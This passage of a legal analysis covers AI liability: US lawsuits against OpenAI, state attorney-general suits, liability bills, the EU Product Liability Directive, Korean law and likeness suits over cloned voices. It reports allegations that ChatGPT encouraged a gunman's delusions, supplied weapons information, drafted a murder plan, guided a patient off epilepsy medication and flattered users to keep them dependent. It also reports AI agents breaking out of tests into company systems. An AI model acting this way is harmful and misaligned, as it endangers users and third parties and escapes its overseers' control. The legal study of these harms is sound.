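Courts are even more reluctant to hold a company liable when a user decides to hurt someone else. On 10 May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in a Florida federal court. According to Rinkerman, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions, gave him information about weapons, and told him when the campus would be busiest. Her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also claims negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for giving a dangerous thing to a person unfit to have it, arguing that OpenAI could have suspended Ikner's account.

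According to Law360, OpenAI wants the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn. Precedent mostly favours OpenAI on the duty to warn. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist must take steps to protect a person whom a patient has threatened, but a Florida appeals court refused to follow it in 1991. OpenAI is also not a therapist, and nobody could have identified Chabba as a victim in advance.

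That argument is weaker against the design claim. Joshi says that ChatGPT had no proper way to pass a dangerous conversation to a human reviewer. It matters for that claim whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence, not whether it knew about Ikner. The problem with her alternative design is privacy, since strangers would read the conversations of many harmless people, including novelists and frightened students. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. Joshi replied in October that the company cannot hide its conduct behind free speech, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

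Other suits involve clearer warnings. The woman who sued in April over an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account says OpenAI refused for months to act, while the company says it suspended the account on 8 April, the day it first learned of the situation (Bloomberg Government). If her account is right, OpenAI cannot make the same argument in her case that it makes about the shooting. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him.

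In April 2026, Judge Seeborg, who wrote the *Bouck* ruling on Meta's adverts, refused OpenAI's request to pause a federal suit over a murder-suicide until the California state courts had finished with a parallel case. He refused partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew of, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). A win for the Raines would therefore not decide Joshi's case.

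### The attorneys general and the social media precedent

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight suits have the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

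The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They say that OpenAI rated its app suitable for children of 12 or 13, broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and rushed out new models without enough testing. They also accuse it of designing flattering, human-sounding models to keep users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of the allegations concern AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, and Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tested them.

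A deception claim lets a state avoid most of the disputes in *Garcia* and *Raine*. The attorney general must show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but need not show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused any particular death. OpenAI's staff also make its public promises, so the company cannot easily say that a machine wrote them. However, general assurances such as "trustworthy" may be too vague for a court to call false.

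The states are following the approach that worked against social media companies. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found such companies liable for harm to young users, and a first federal test trial was due in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general. The state itself brought the New Mexico case. In the California case, the judge had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023, and the jury decided on negligence. Plaintiffs can therefore win over a harmful design even where a court does not consider the software a product.

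Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, says that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies had. Their Section 230 defence is probably weaker, though OpenAI still relies on it against the Raines. Their free speech defence may be stronger, because a chatbot's flattery consists entirely of words, whereas a jury can consider endless scrolling without looking at any post.

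### Bills and statutes

Legislators have proposed to settle some of these disputes by statute, in opposite directions.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Congress) | Makes AI systems products and creates a federal claim against developers | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| SB 3590 (Illinois) | Creates claims against developers over design, warnings and broken express warranties | Introduced February 2026 |
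| AB 316 (California) | Bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| RISE Act (Congress) | Shields developers when professionals use their AI with clients | Introduced June 2025; not passed |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (Congress) | Would have blocked most state rules specific to AI for ten years | Passed the House in May 2025; the Senate removed it 99 to 1 |

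The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would help claimants most. It would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product and stop developers from using contract terms to escape liability. States could keep their own stronger laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Product Liability Act* (SB 3590, 2026) is similar but covers deployers in more detail. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it made a material and substantial change to the product, or if it intentionally misused the product contrary to the express warranty and that misuse caused the harm. A business that only resells a chatbot under its own brand would probably fall outside both rules.

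California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly at fault. OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine* are of this kind, so the law has little effect on its defense.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers who publish technical details of their models from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses the AI to serve a client. A patient harmed by a wrong dose would have to sue the doctor instead of the developer. The bill would not protect developers when someone asks the chatbot directly, because no professional is there to catch the error. The failed moratorium on state AI laws would have left general tort law in place, but it could have blocked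 state liability rules written specifically for AI, such as the Illinois bill.

### The wrong dose

In most of the suits against OpenAI, the injury resulted from someone's decision to do harm. The fan, by contrast, only wanted to take a medicine correctly and did what the chatbot advised, which makes causation easier to prove. The closest real suits are of this type. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They say she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero with ChatGPT's help (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026)). According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that the chatbot designed the tapering schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The Florida pastor with the embolism makes a similar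 complaint about delayed care.

The harder question for the fan is whether a wrong number is a product defect or just wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It said software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot that answers any question looks like the encyclopedia, while a medication assistant that asks for the patient's weight and returns a number looks more like the chart. The fan's case is therefore stronger if the deployer advertised the service for health questions.

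Under *Garcia*, the fan should also challenge the decision to let a language model state doses without looking them up, rather than the sentence itself. The alternative design would recognise dose questions, look up the drug's official label, and give only the figure printed there. It would refer the user to a pharmacist if it found no label or if the user mentioned another medicine.

To illustrate the risk-utility test with invented numbers, suppose that one dosage answer in 100,000 puts someone in hospital at a cost of $50,000, an expected harm of 50 cents per answer. If a label lookup costs one cent and prevents four fifths of those injuries, it saves 40 cents for each cent spent, and a jury could easily find the design without it unreasonable. Refusing every medical question would be a weaker proposal because it would also withhold correct answers from people who cannot reach a doctor.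 The company would reply that its real error rate is much lower, or that lookups often fail on misspelt drug names. The company's test results would be the best evidence on both points, so the fan needs the case to reach discovery.

If a court allows it, the consumer-expectations test would be a simpler way to prove a defect, because someone who gets a precise dose in a confident tone may reasonably expect it to be right. The defence would point to the notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The fan can call the notice inadequate because it does not identify the risk of an overdose, but only if the fan read it.

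The fan can sue the deployer as the seller of the finished service, but holding the developer liable is harder. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker on two grounds. A supplier can be liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. She noted that merely publishing technology that others later copy would not be enough. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses would argue that it took no part in designing this service. The fan would then have to show that the model itself was defective, which would be difficult if other deployers had connected the same model to drug labels without such accidents.

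## Product liability for AI in the European Union and Korea

In the European Union, a person injured by a newly launched chatbot will soon not have to argue that software is a product, as Megan Garcia did in Florida. Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, and makers are liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text that legislators prepared for the directive in September 2024, names AI systems as an example of software in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Under the recitals, it does not matter whether customers install the software or use it online. Korea's Product Liability Act still covers only manufactured or processed movable things, so a Korean court could reject the same claim at the outset.

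The Directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. It covers products that a company first places on the EU market, or first puts into service there, after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

The 1985 rules still govern older products, which include most of today's chatbots. ChatGPT has been available in Europe since 2022, but OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times. Under the recitals, a product counts as newly supplied when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. If product safety law doesn't define what is substantial, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create, change or increase a hazard. The first chatbot cases may well depend on whether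 a new model meets this test. A claimant would argue that it does, and the company would reply that it had always planned to change models.

### Defects, learning and updates

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, a standard that resembles the American consumer-expectations test. The text does not require the claimant to propose a safer design, although German courts considered safer alternatives under the old law and will probably continue to do so.

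Under Article 7, courts also weigh circumstances such as foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that no employee chose the harmful sentence. Releasing an improved version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a company can strengthen its safeguards without conceding a defect.

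Some of OpenAI's arguments in the *Raine* case would be weaker under these rules. The age rule in its terms of use would help it less, because foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children, and Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit liability to the injured person. A warning also cannot make a defective product safe. OpenAI could still ask a court to reduce the award for the user's own fault.

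Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence for defects in software, faulty updates and missing updates needed for safety, as long as the product is within the maker's control. A maker that can send updates has control, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the service. The Directive creates no separate duty to issue updates, but a company is liable for injuries caused by the lack of a necessary update, unless it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

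### The companies that can be liable

Anyone who develops a product, or presents it as their own by putting their name on it, is a manufacturer. The deployer that sold the fan a medical answer under its own brand is therefore liable even though it did not build the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the deployer's service defective. It avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the service or from the deployer's instructions. This is easier for the fan than American law, because the developer has to prove where the defect came from. If both companies are liable, the fan can recover the full amount from either, and the companies divide the cost between themselves.

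Under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce what a company owes the victim. With that rule, the family in the Miami Autopilot case could have claimed all of the compensation from Tesla, not just Tesla's one-third share, and Tesla could then have sought to recover part of it from the driver.

If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. This lets a claimant sue someone within the EU, although a chatbot that customers use over the internet may not have an importer.

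Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model on a public repository is normally exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid service is liable for its defects. Supplying software in return for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software businesses, Januschewsky (2026) suspects that even a free download on a company's website falls outside the exemption.

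AI developers often call a model "open" when they have published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model whose licence forbids some uses may not qualify. It is also unclear whether a developer acts commercially when it gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

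### The harms that count

Article 6 limits compensation to particular kinds of harm. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Harm | Example | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | The fan's overdose | Yes |
| Psychological injury | Depression after months of harmful chatbot conversations | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | A cleaning robot floods a flat | Yes, except for the robot itself and property used only for work |
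| Loss of data | An AI agent deletes family photographs | Yes, except for data used for work |
| Financial loss alone | An AI agent buys the wrong shares | No |
| Breach of privacy | A chatbot reveals a private address | No |
| Discrimination | A hiring tool rejects older applicants | No |

Compensation for a covered harm includes the financial losses that follow from it, such as medical bills and lost wages. Januschewsky notes that the Directive removes an old rule that deducted €500 from property claims. Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. Only human beings can claim, so a company like Wolf River Electric could not use the Directive even if a chatbot had destroyed its equipment.

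ActuIA contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's position that customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive would not change that, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

The Directive's list of compensable damage also omits harm to reputation and loss of control over one's face and voice. The singer must therefore rely on existing personality rights and data protection rules, which the Directive leaves intact. People who become ill because of deepfakes may be an exception. If Grok altered a picture to undress a woman and she was diagnosed with depression as a result, she could claim for the depression and the income she lost because of it. She could argue that the public can expect an image tool to refuse such requests. xAI would probably answer that product safety law does not protect dignity. The claim would be new, but the Directive does not rule it out.

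### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would often be impossible without the company's records, so under Article 9 a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. Under the recitals, the company may also have to compile new documents from its existing records, and a judge can require it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Defendants can ask for evidence too, so a chatbot company could seek the claimant's other conversations.

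Article 10 also contains several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, or if the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. Under the recitals, the second ground covers products that do not keep the operating logs required by law, which could matter for AI systems, and an example of the third is a glass bottle that explodes. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect.

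The most important presumption for AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. In Germany, for example, a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact to a degree that silences reasonable doubt. If an expert considered a defect only somewhat more likely than not, the claimant would lose under that standard but might satisfy the presumption.

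A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product. A developer might argue that nobody can predict every sentence a language model will write, but this argument is weak if the court defines the defect as a tendency to invent medical facts, because researchers have long known about that tendency. The argument is stronger for a dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances and that no reasonable test would have revealed.

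### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had completed theirs. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but on 4 December the parliament's website still listed no government bill.

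A claimant cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline for implementing the Directive, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. That may not be enough in Austria, where the 1988 statute covers only physical movable things. The claimant could then try to recover the loss from the state for its delay.

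National laws will also differ, even though the Directive generally forbids states to offer more or less protection than it does. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that nine states, including Germany and the Netherlands, chose to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft omits it. The Danish draft lets courts order companies to compile new documents. The Finnish draft limits orders to existing evidence, which seems hard to reconcile with the recitals. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden set a lower threshold for the presumption about complex products, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this. A claimant suing over the same chatbot may therefore have a better chance in Finland than in Germany.

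### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People with harms outside the Directive's list, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, depend mainly on national laws that require fault. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage and applied a rebuttable "presumption of causality". If the applicant had shown, for instance, that the employer ignored its legal duty to supervise the tool, and that this had probably influenced the rejection, the court could have presumed a causal link between the employer's failure and the rejection. The applicant would still have had to prove the employer's fault.

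The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on it, told Euronews (2025) that this would mean "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". In May, Parliament's consumer protection committee instead called the proposal redundant given the AI Act and the new product rules, and criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios without market data (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*).

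A study Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither the product rules nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI. It recommended strict liability for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025. In December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

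#### The October 2026 debate

After AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules in a plenary debate on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, and asked for an act that also covered AI testing and development.

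The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. She also warned that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the withdrawn proposal, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Unlike Kokalari, the conservative Voss proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements.

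The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because its fines go to public authorities. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, made this point in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), and added that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. The new Product Liability Directive would also help little after an intrusion by an AI agent, because the typical victim is a company and a model under test in California is not on the EU market.

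Reviving the withdrawn 2022 proposal would not give van Sparrentak what she wants, though, because it only made fault claims easier to prove, whereas the maker of an exploding charger is liable without fault. The proposal would help the rejected job applicant, and perhaps a hacked company that could show carelessness. Only a strict liability law of the kind the July 2025 study recommended would treat AI companies like charger makers for harms outside the Directive.

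### Korea's Product Liability Act

Korea's Product Liability Act, in force since 2002, defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable thing, including one built into another movable or into a building. The Civil Act limits "things" to physical objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can control. A court can treat software inside a car or a medical device as part of that object. A chatbot used through a website is not part of such an object, so the Product Liability Act probably does not cover it, although the wording is open to some argument.

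The Act recognises the same three kinds of defect as American law. A design is defective if the maker failed to adopt a reasonable alternative that could have reduced or prevented the harm. Makers have a defence if science could not have revealed the defect when they supplied the product. They lose it if they later learned of the defect, or could have, and failed to take suitable measures to prevent harm. The Act therefore gives makers responsibilities after a sale, though less explicitly than the EU's rules on software updates do.

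#### The presumption of defect

Since April 2018, Article 3-2 of Korea's Product Liability Act has let a court presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the claimant's harm. The claimant must prove that the harm occurred during normal use of the product, that it came from a cause within the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by proving another cause.

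Normal use can be hard to prove. In December 2022, 12-year-old Lee Do-hyun died after a car driven by his grandmother accelerated out of control in Gangneung. His family sued the manufacturer, KG Mobility, and blamed the software in the car's electronic control unit. In May 2025 a court rejected the claim because it concluded that the grandmother had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake. Lawmakers have proposed amendments, known as "Do-hyun's law", that would place more of the burden of proof on manufacturers. The amendments would not help the user of an online chatbot unless the definition of a product also changed.

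The Korean presumption would suit chatbot cases better than car cases, because the company usually has a complete record of what the user typed and what the system answered. But the claimant would have difficulty getting that record, because the Korean Act has no disclosure rule like Article 9 of the EU Directive and claimants must rely on the more limited orders available under ordinary civil procedure.

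#### Triple damages

A maker that knew of a defect and failed to take the necessary measures can owe up to three times the actual loss if serious injury or death results. The National Assembly added this rule after toxic humidifier disinfectants killed many people. The court sets the multiple based on factors such as how deliberate the inaction was, how serious the harm was and how much the company gained.

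For a loss of 200 million won, the maximum under Korea's rule would be 600 million. The rule could matter a good deal for AI in physical products, because companies learn of dangerous behaviour from users' reports and test results. A letter describing an earlier injury would be the obvious evidence of knowledge, much as Starbuck's letters to Google are in defamation law. The EU Directive has no comparable multiplier.

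### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and to label generated content. High-impact AI is AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, prepare explanations of how the system reaches its results, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce safety risks over the model's life.

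The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The Act does not give injured people a claim for damages.

A claimant can cite a breach as evidence of negligence under Article 750 of the Civil Act. If a company offered a high-impact medical system without any risk management plan, a judge could easily find it negligent, but the claimant would still have to show that the missing plan led to her injury. EU law partly eases this burden, since breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect. Private claims are more important in Korea because the fine of 30 million won could be a minor expense for a large company.

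### The wrong dose in both systems

Suppose the deployer launches its medical chatbot in Germany and Korea in January 2027, and the fan goes to hospital after taking a wrong dose on its advice. In Germany, the deployer's best argument would be that the fan followed bad information, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, along with the content of digital files such as e-books.

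The EU Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old law in *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, and the Court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The fan would reply that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas the chatbot calculated an answer for one user. The recitals state that software can cause damage "through its execution", and they treat live traffic data as a component of a navigation system, even though bad traffic data causes harm because people believe it. The fan has the better argument, especially if the deployer sold the chatbot as a medication assistant. If every answer counted as mere information, the Directive would hardly cover chatbots,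 even though its recitals expressly include AI systems among products. But the Court of Justice has not decided the point, and a company could reasonably litigate it to a final judgment.

If the fan wins that argument, the rest of the case is fairly strong. The public can expect a medication assistant not to invent doses, and a notice that it makes mistakes does not cure the defect. The fan could ask for test results and records of similar errors. Giving a dose ten times the one on the label might count as an obvious malfunction. An overdose is a typical result of a wrong dose, so the court would presume causation. The deployer and the developer could both owe the fan hospital bills, lost wages and, under German law, compensation for pain. The amount could be reduced if the fan was careless, for example by ignoring the leaflet in the box.

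In Korea, the fan would probably have to sue under Article 750 and prove that the deployer or developer was negligent. The best evidence would be that a simple check against official drug labels would have caught the error, as in the American case, or that the company had ignored earlier complaints. The fan would have no presumption of defect, no triple damages and no special right to the company's test results. For a high-impact AI service, the records that the AI Basic Act requires could help if the court ordered the company to produce them.

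The result would be different if the same model ran inside an electronic pill dispenser that measured out the wrong dose. The dispenser is a movable thing, so the Product Liability Act would apply to its maker. The court could presume a defect because the fan had used the dispenser normally, the maker controlled the software, and a dispenser does not ordinarily give an overdose unless something is wrong with it. If the maker had known of earlier overdoses and done nothing, it could owe up to three times the fan's loss.

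## Why likeness law was used early against synthetic media

In May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Canadian voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, in New York. According to Standing's *Complaint* (2021), the Institute of Acoustics had hired her years earlier to record speech, supposedly for Chinese translations. In November 2020 she discovered that TikTok had turned her recordings into the female voice that reads users' captions aloud, including obscene ones. Her first claim was under the right of publicity.

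TikTok changed the voice the same month (Schroeder, *TikTok adds new text-to-speech voice after original actor sues*) and later reportedly agreed to settle (Thalen, *TikTok settles lawsuit with voice actress who says they used her voice*). The voice actress's case is the earliest well-documented likeness suit over a synthetic voice. Whether likeness law came first depends on what one counts.

### Four meanings of "first"

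The tables list the earliest well-documented event of each kind. Local courts may have acted earlier without attracting attention, so "none confirmed" does not mean that no such event occurred.

**United States**

| First | Likeness law | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | May 2021, Standing against ByteDance | Copyright: May 2020, over a legal search tool; November 2022, over GitHub's code generator. Defamation: June 2023, *Walters* |
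| Statute aimed at synthetic media | 2020, New York, for dead performers | Sexual deepfakes: 2019, Virginia. Election deepfakes: 2019, Texas |
| Injunction or similar order | None confirmed | Data protection: 2021, an FTC order that the photo app Everalbum delete its face-recognition models |
| Award | None confirmed | None confirmed, though Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit |

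**European Union**

| First | Likeness law | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | The Berlin dubbing actor's case, decided August 2025 | Copyright: 2023, a photographer against the dataset maker LAION, in Hamburg |
| Statute aimed at synthetic media | 2024, France's criminal rule on undisclosed AI imitations | 2024, the AI Act's labelling duty and the directive on sexual deepfakes |
| Injunction or similar order | None confirmed | Data protection: February 2023, Italy's order against the companion chatbot Replika. Defamation: September 2025, Hamburg. Copyright: November 2025, Munich, over song lyrics in ChatGPT |
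| Award | August 2025, Berlin, €4,000 | Copyright: November 2025, Munich, with the amount still to be fixed |

**Korea**

| First | Likeness law | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | The theme-song singer's case, decided July 2025 | Data protection: 2021, over the chatbot Iruda. Copyright: January 2025, broadcasters against Naver |
| Statute aimed at synthetic media | None; the 2022 publicity rule covers any technology | Sexual deepfakes: March 2020. Election deepfakes: December 2023 |
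| Injunction or similar order | July 2025, against the sale of the singer's synthetic voice | Data protection: April 2021, the regulator's order against Iruda's maker |
| Award | None confirmed | Data protection: June 2025, small sums for people whose private messages had trained Iruda |

Likeness law was rarely the first law used against synthetic media. Legislators in the United States and Korea addressed sexual deepfakes before cloned performers, and data protection regulators in Italy and Korea stopped chatbots before any court stopped a cloned voice. Copyright owners also sued earlier and more often than people enforcing publicity rights. Proskauer's *The King Is Back in the Digital Era* reports that copyright suits attracted the most attention while publicity cases were only beginning.

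Individuals did win rulings over the output of generative systems first under likeness law. Judge Oetken let the voice actors' suit against Lovo go ahead on 10 July 2025, the Seoul court granted its injunction on 21 July, and the Berlin court ruled for the dubbing actor on 20 August. OpenAI had won the *Walters* defamation case that May. The lead was short in Germany, where Campact obtained its order against xAI a month after the Berlin ruling. Earlier, the German publisher Funke had paid €200,000 to the family of the racing driver Michael Schumacher over a 2023 magazine "interview" that AI had invented.

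### The right already existed

New York's sections 50 and 51 date from 1903, and Judge Oetken applied them to the clone of Lehrman's voice without amendment. Sheffner (2026), a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, notes in *From Merchandise to Movies* that laws of this kind don't depend on technology. An advertiser who uses a person's face without permission is liable whether the picture came from a camera or a model.

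The US Copyright Office, however, found existing law inadequate and concluded that "new federal legislation is urgently needed" (quoted in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, 2025). *When the Screen Lies* (2025), a note in the Fordham Law Review, calls the patchwork of state laws ineffective against replicas.

The gaps Sheffner identifies are the limit to commercial uses and Section 230's protection for platforms. Neither hindered Standing or Lehrman, because each sued a company that supplied the voice as part of its own product. The old right was much better suited to that kind of defendant than to an anonymous uploader. Its age cannot be the whole explanation, since defamation law is far older and Walters lost his defamation case.

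### The victim can recognise the copy

Most people can recognise their own voice and face, and so can their friends. A friend recognised Standing's voice on TikTok, according to Alnajar, writing for a Canadian law school's blog. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool usually has no similar clue that they were harmed.

Recognition depends heavily on luck, though. According to the French law firm DDG, Lehrman learned of his clone, "Kyle Snow", only because an episode of Deadline's Strike Talk used it. If a company had used the clone only in staff training videos, he might never have known. Recognising a copy also doesn't reveal who made it, as Korea's intellectual property agency found in most of the cases it shared with entertainment companies.

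### The output is itself the evidence

The singer in the furniture advert can play it to a judge as evidence. The wrong is complete when the shop owner publishes the advert, so there is no later decision by a user to argue about. In the Raine case, by contrast, the parties have to reconstruct months of conversation and ask what a teenager would have done without the chatbot.

A recording of a synthetic voice can prove that it resembles a person's voice, but not that the developer copied that person. Two people can sound alike, and a synthetic voice can resemble someone whose recordings the developer never used. Scarlett Johansson complained publicly in May 2024 that a ChatGPT voice sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress but withdrew the voice, so no court had to decide the dispute.

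Standing and Lehrman were in a better position because both had supplied recordings and could identify the recipients. Lehrman also had the Fiverr messages. Causation was easy to show in these early cases in large part because the plaintiffs had these records. The musicians suing Suno have no such records, so their dispute over what a prompt retrieves is harder.

### Claimants rarely have to prove carelessness

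Walters lost his defamation claim partly because he could not identify what a reasonable AI company would have done differently. Lehrman did not have to, because his claim under sections 50 and 51 depends on whether Lovo used his voice in trade without written consent. The Berlin actor also recovered a licence fee without proving fault.

Tennessee's newer ban and the NO FAKES bill are more demanding because both generally require knowledge. They cover films and songs as well as adverts, so legislators had reason to protect people who republish a clip in good faith. As legislation extends likeness law to more kinds of speech, the law loses some of the simplicity that made the old claim attractive.

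Strict liability doctrines can also be slow to use. Product liability is strict in principle, but families suing chatbot companies have spent the first years of their cases arguing over whether a chatbot is a product and whether its design was defective.

### Injunctions and fixed sums

For a performer who competes with her own clone, quick removal is worth more than damages years later. Standing asked for an injunction, and TikTok replaced her voice before a judge had to rule on the request. The estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of the podcast Dudesy in January 2024 over an AI imitation of him, and they agreed within months to take it down. The Seoul singer also relied on an injunction.

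Fixed damages explain less of the early use of likeness law. Standing's complaint gives a figure only for copyright, up to $150,000 per infringement, and leaves her publicity damages to be determined at trial. The copyright claim also refers to her "copyrighted tattoo designs", wording evidently left over from another case. Her lawyer was willing to stretch copyright law to seek its damages, and publicity law offered nothing comparable.

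Some states allow larger awards. In Tennessee, a court can triple the damages for knowing use of a voice replica, and adds lawyers' fees if the victim served in the armed forces, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Lehrman and Sage dealt with the problem of small claims differently, by proposing a class action for at least $5 million.

### Unions, labels and estates lobby for the law

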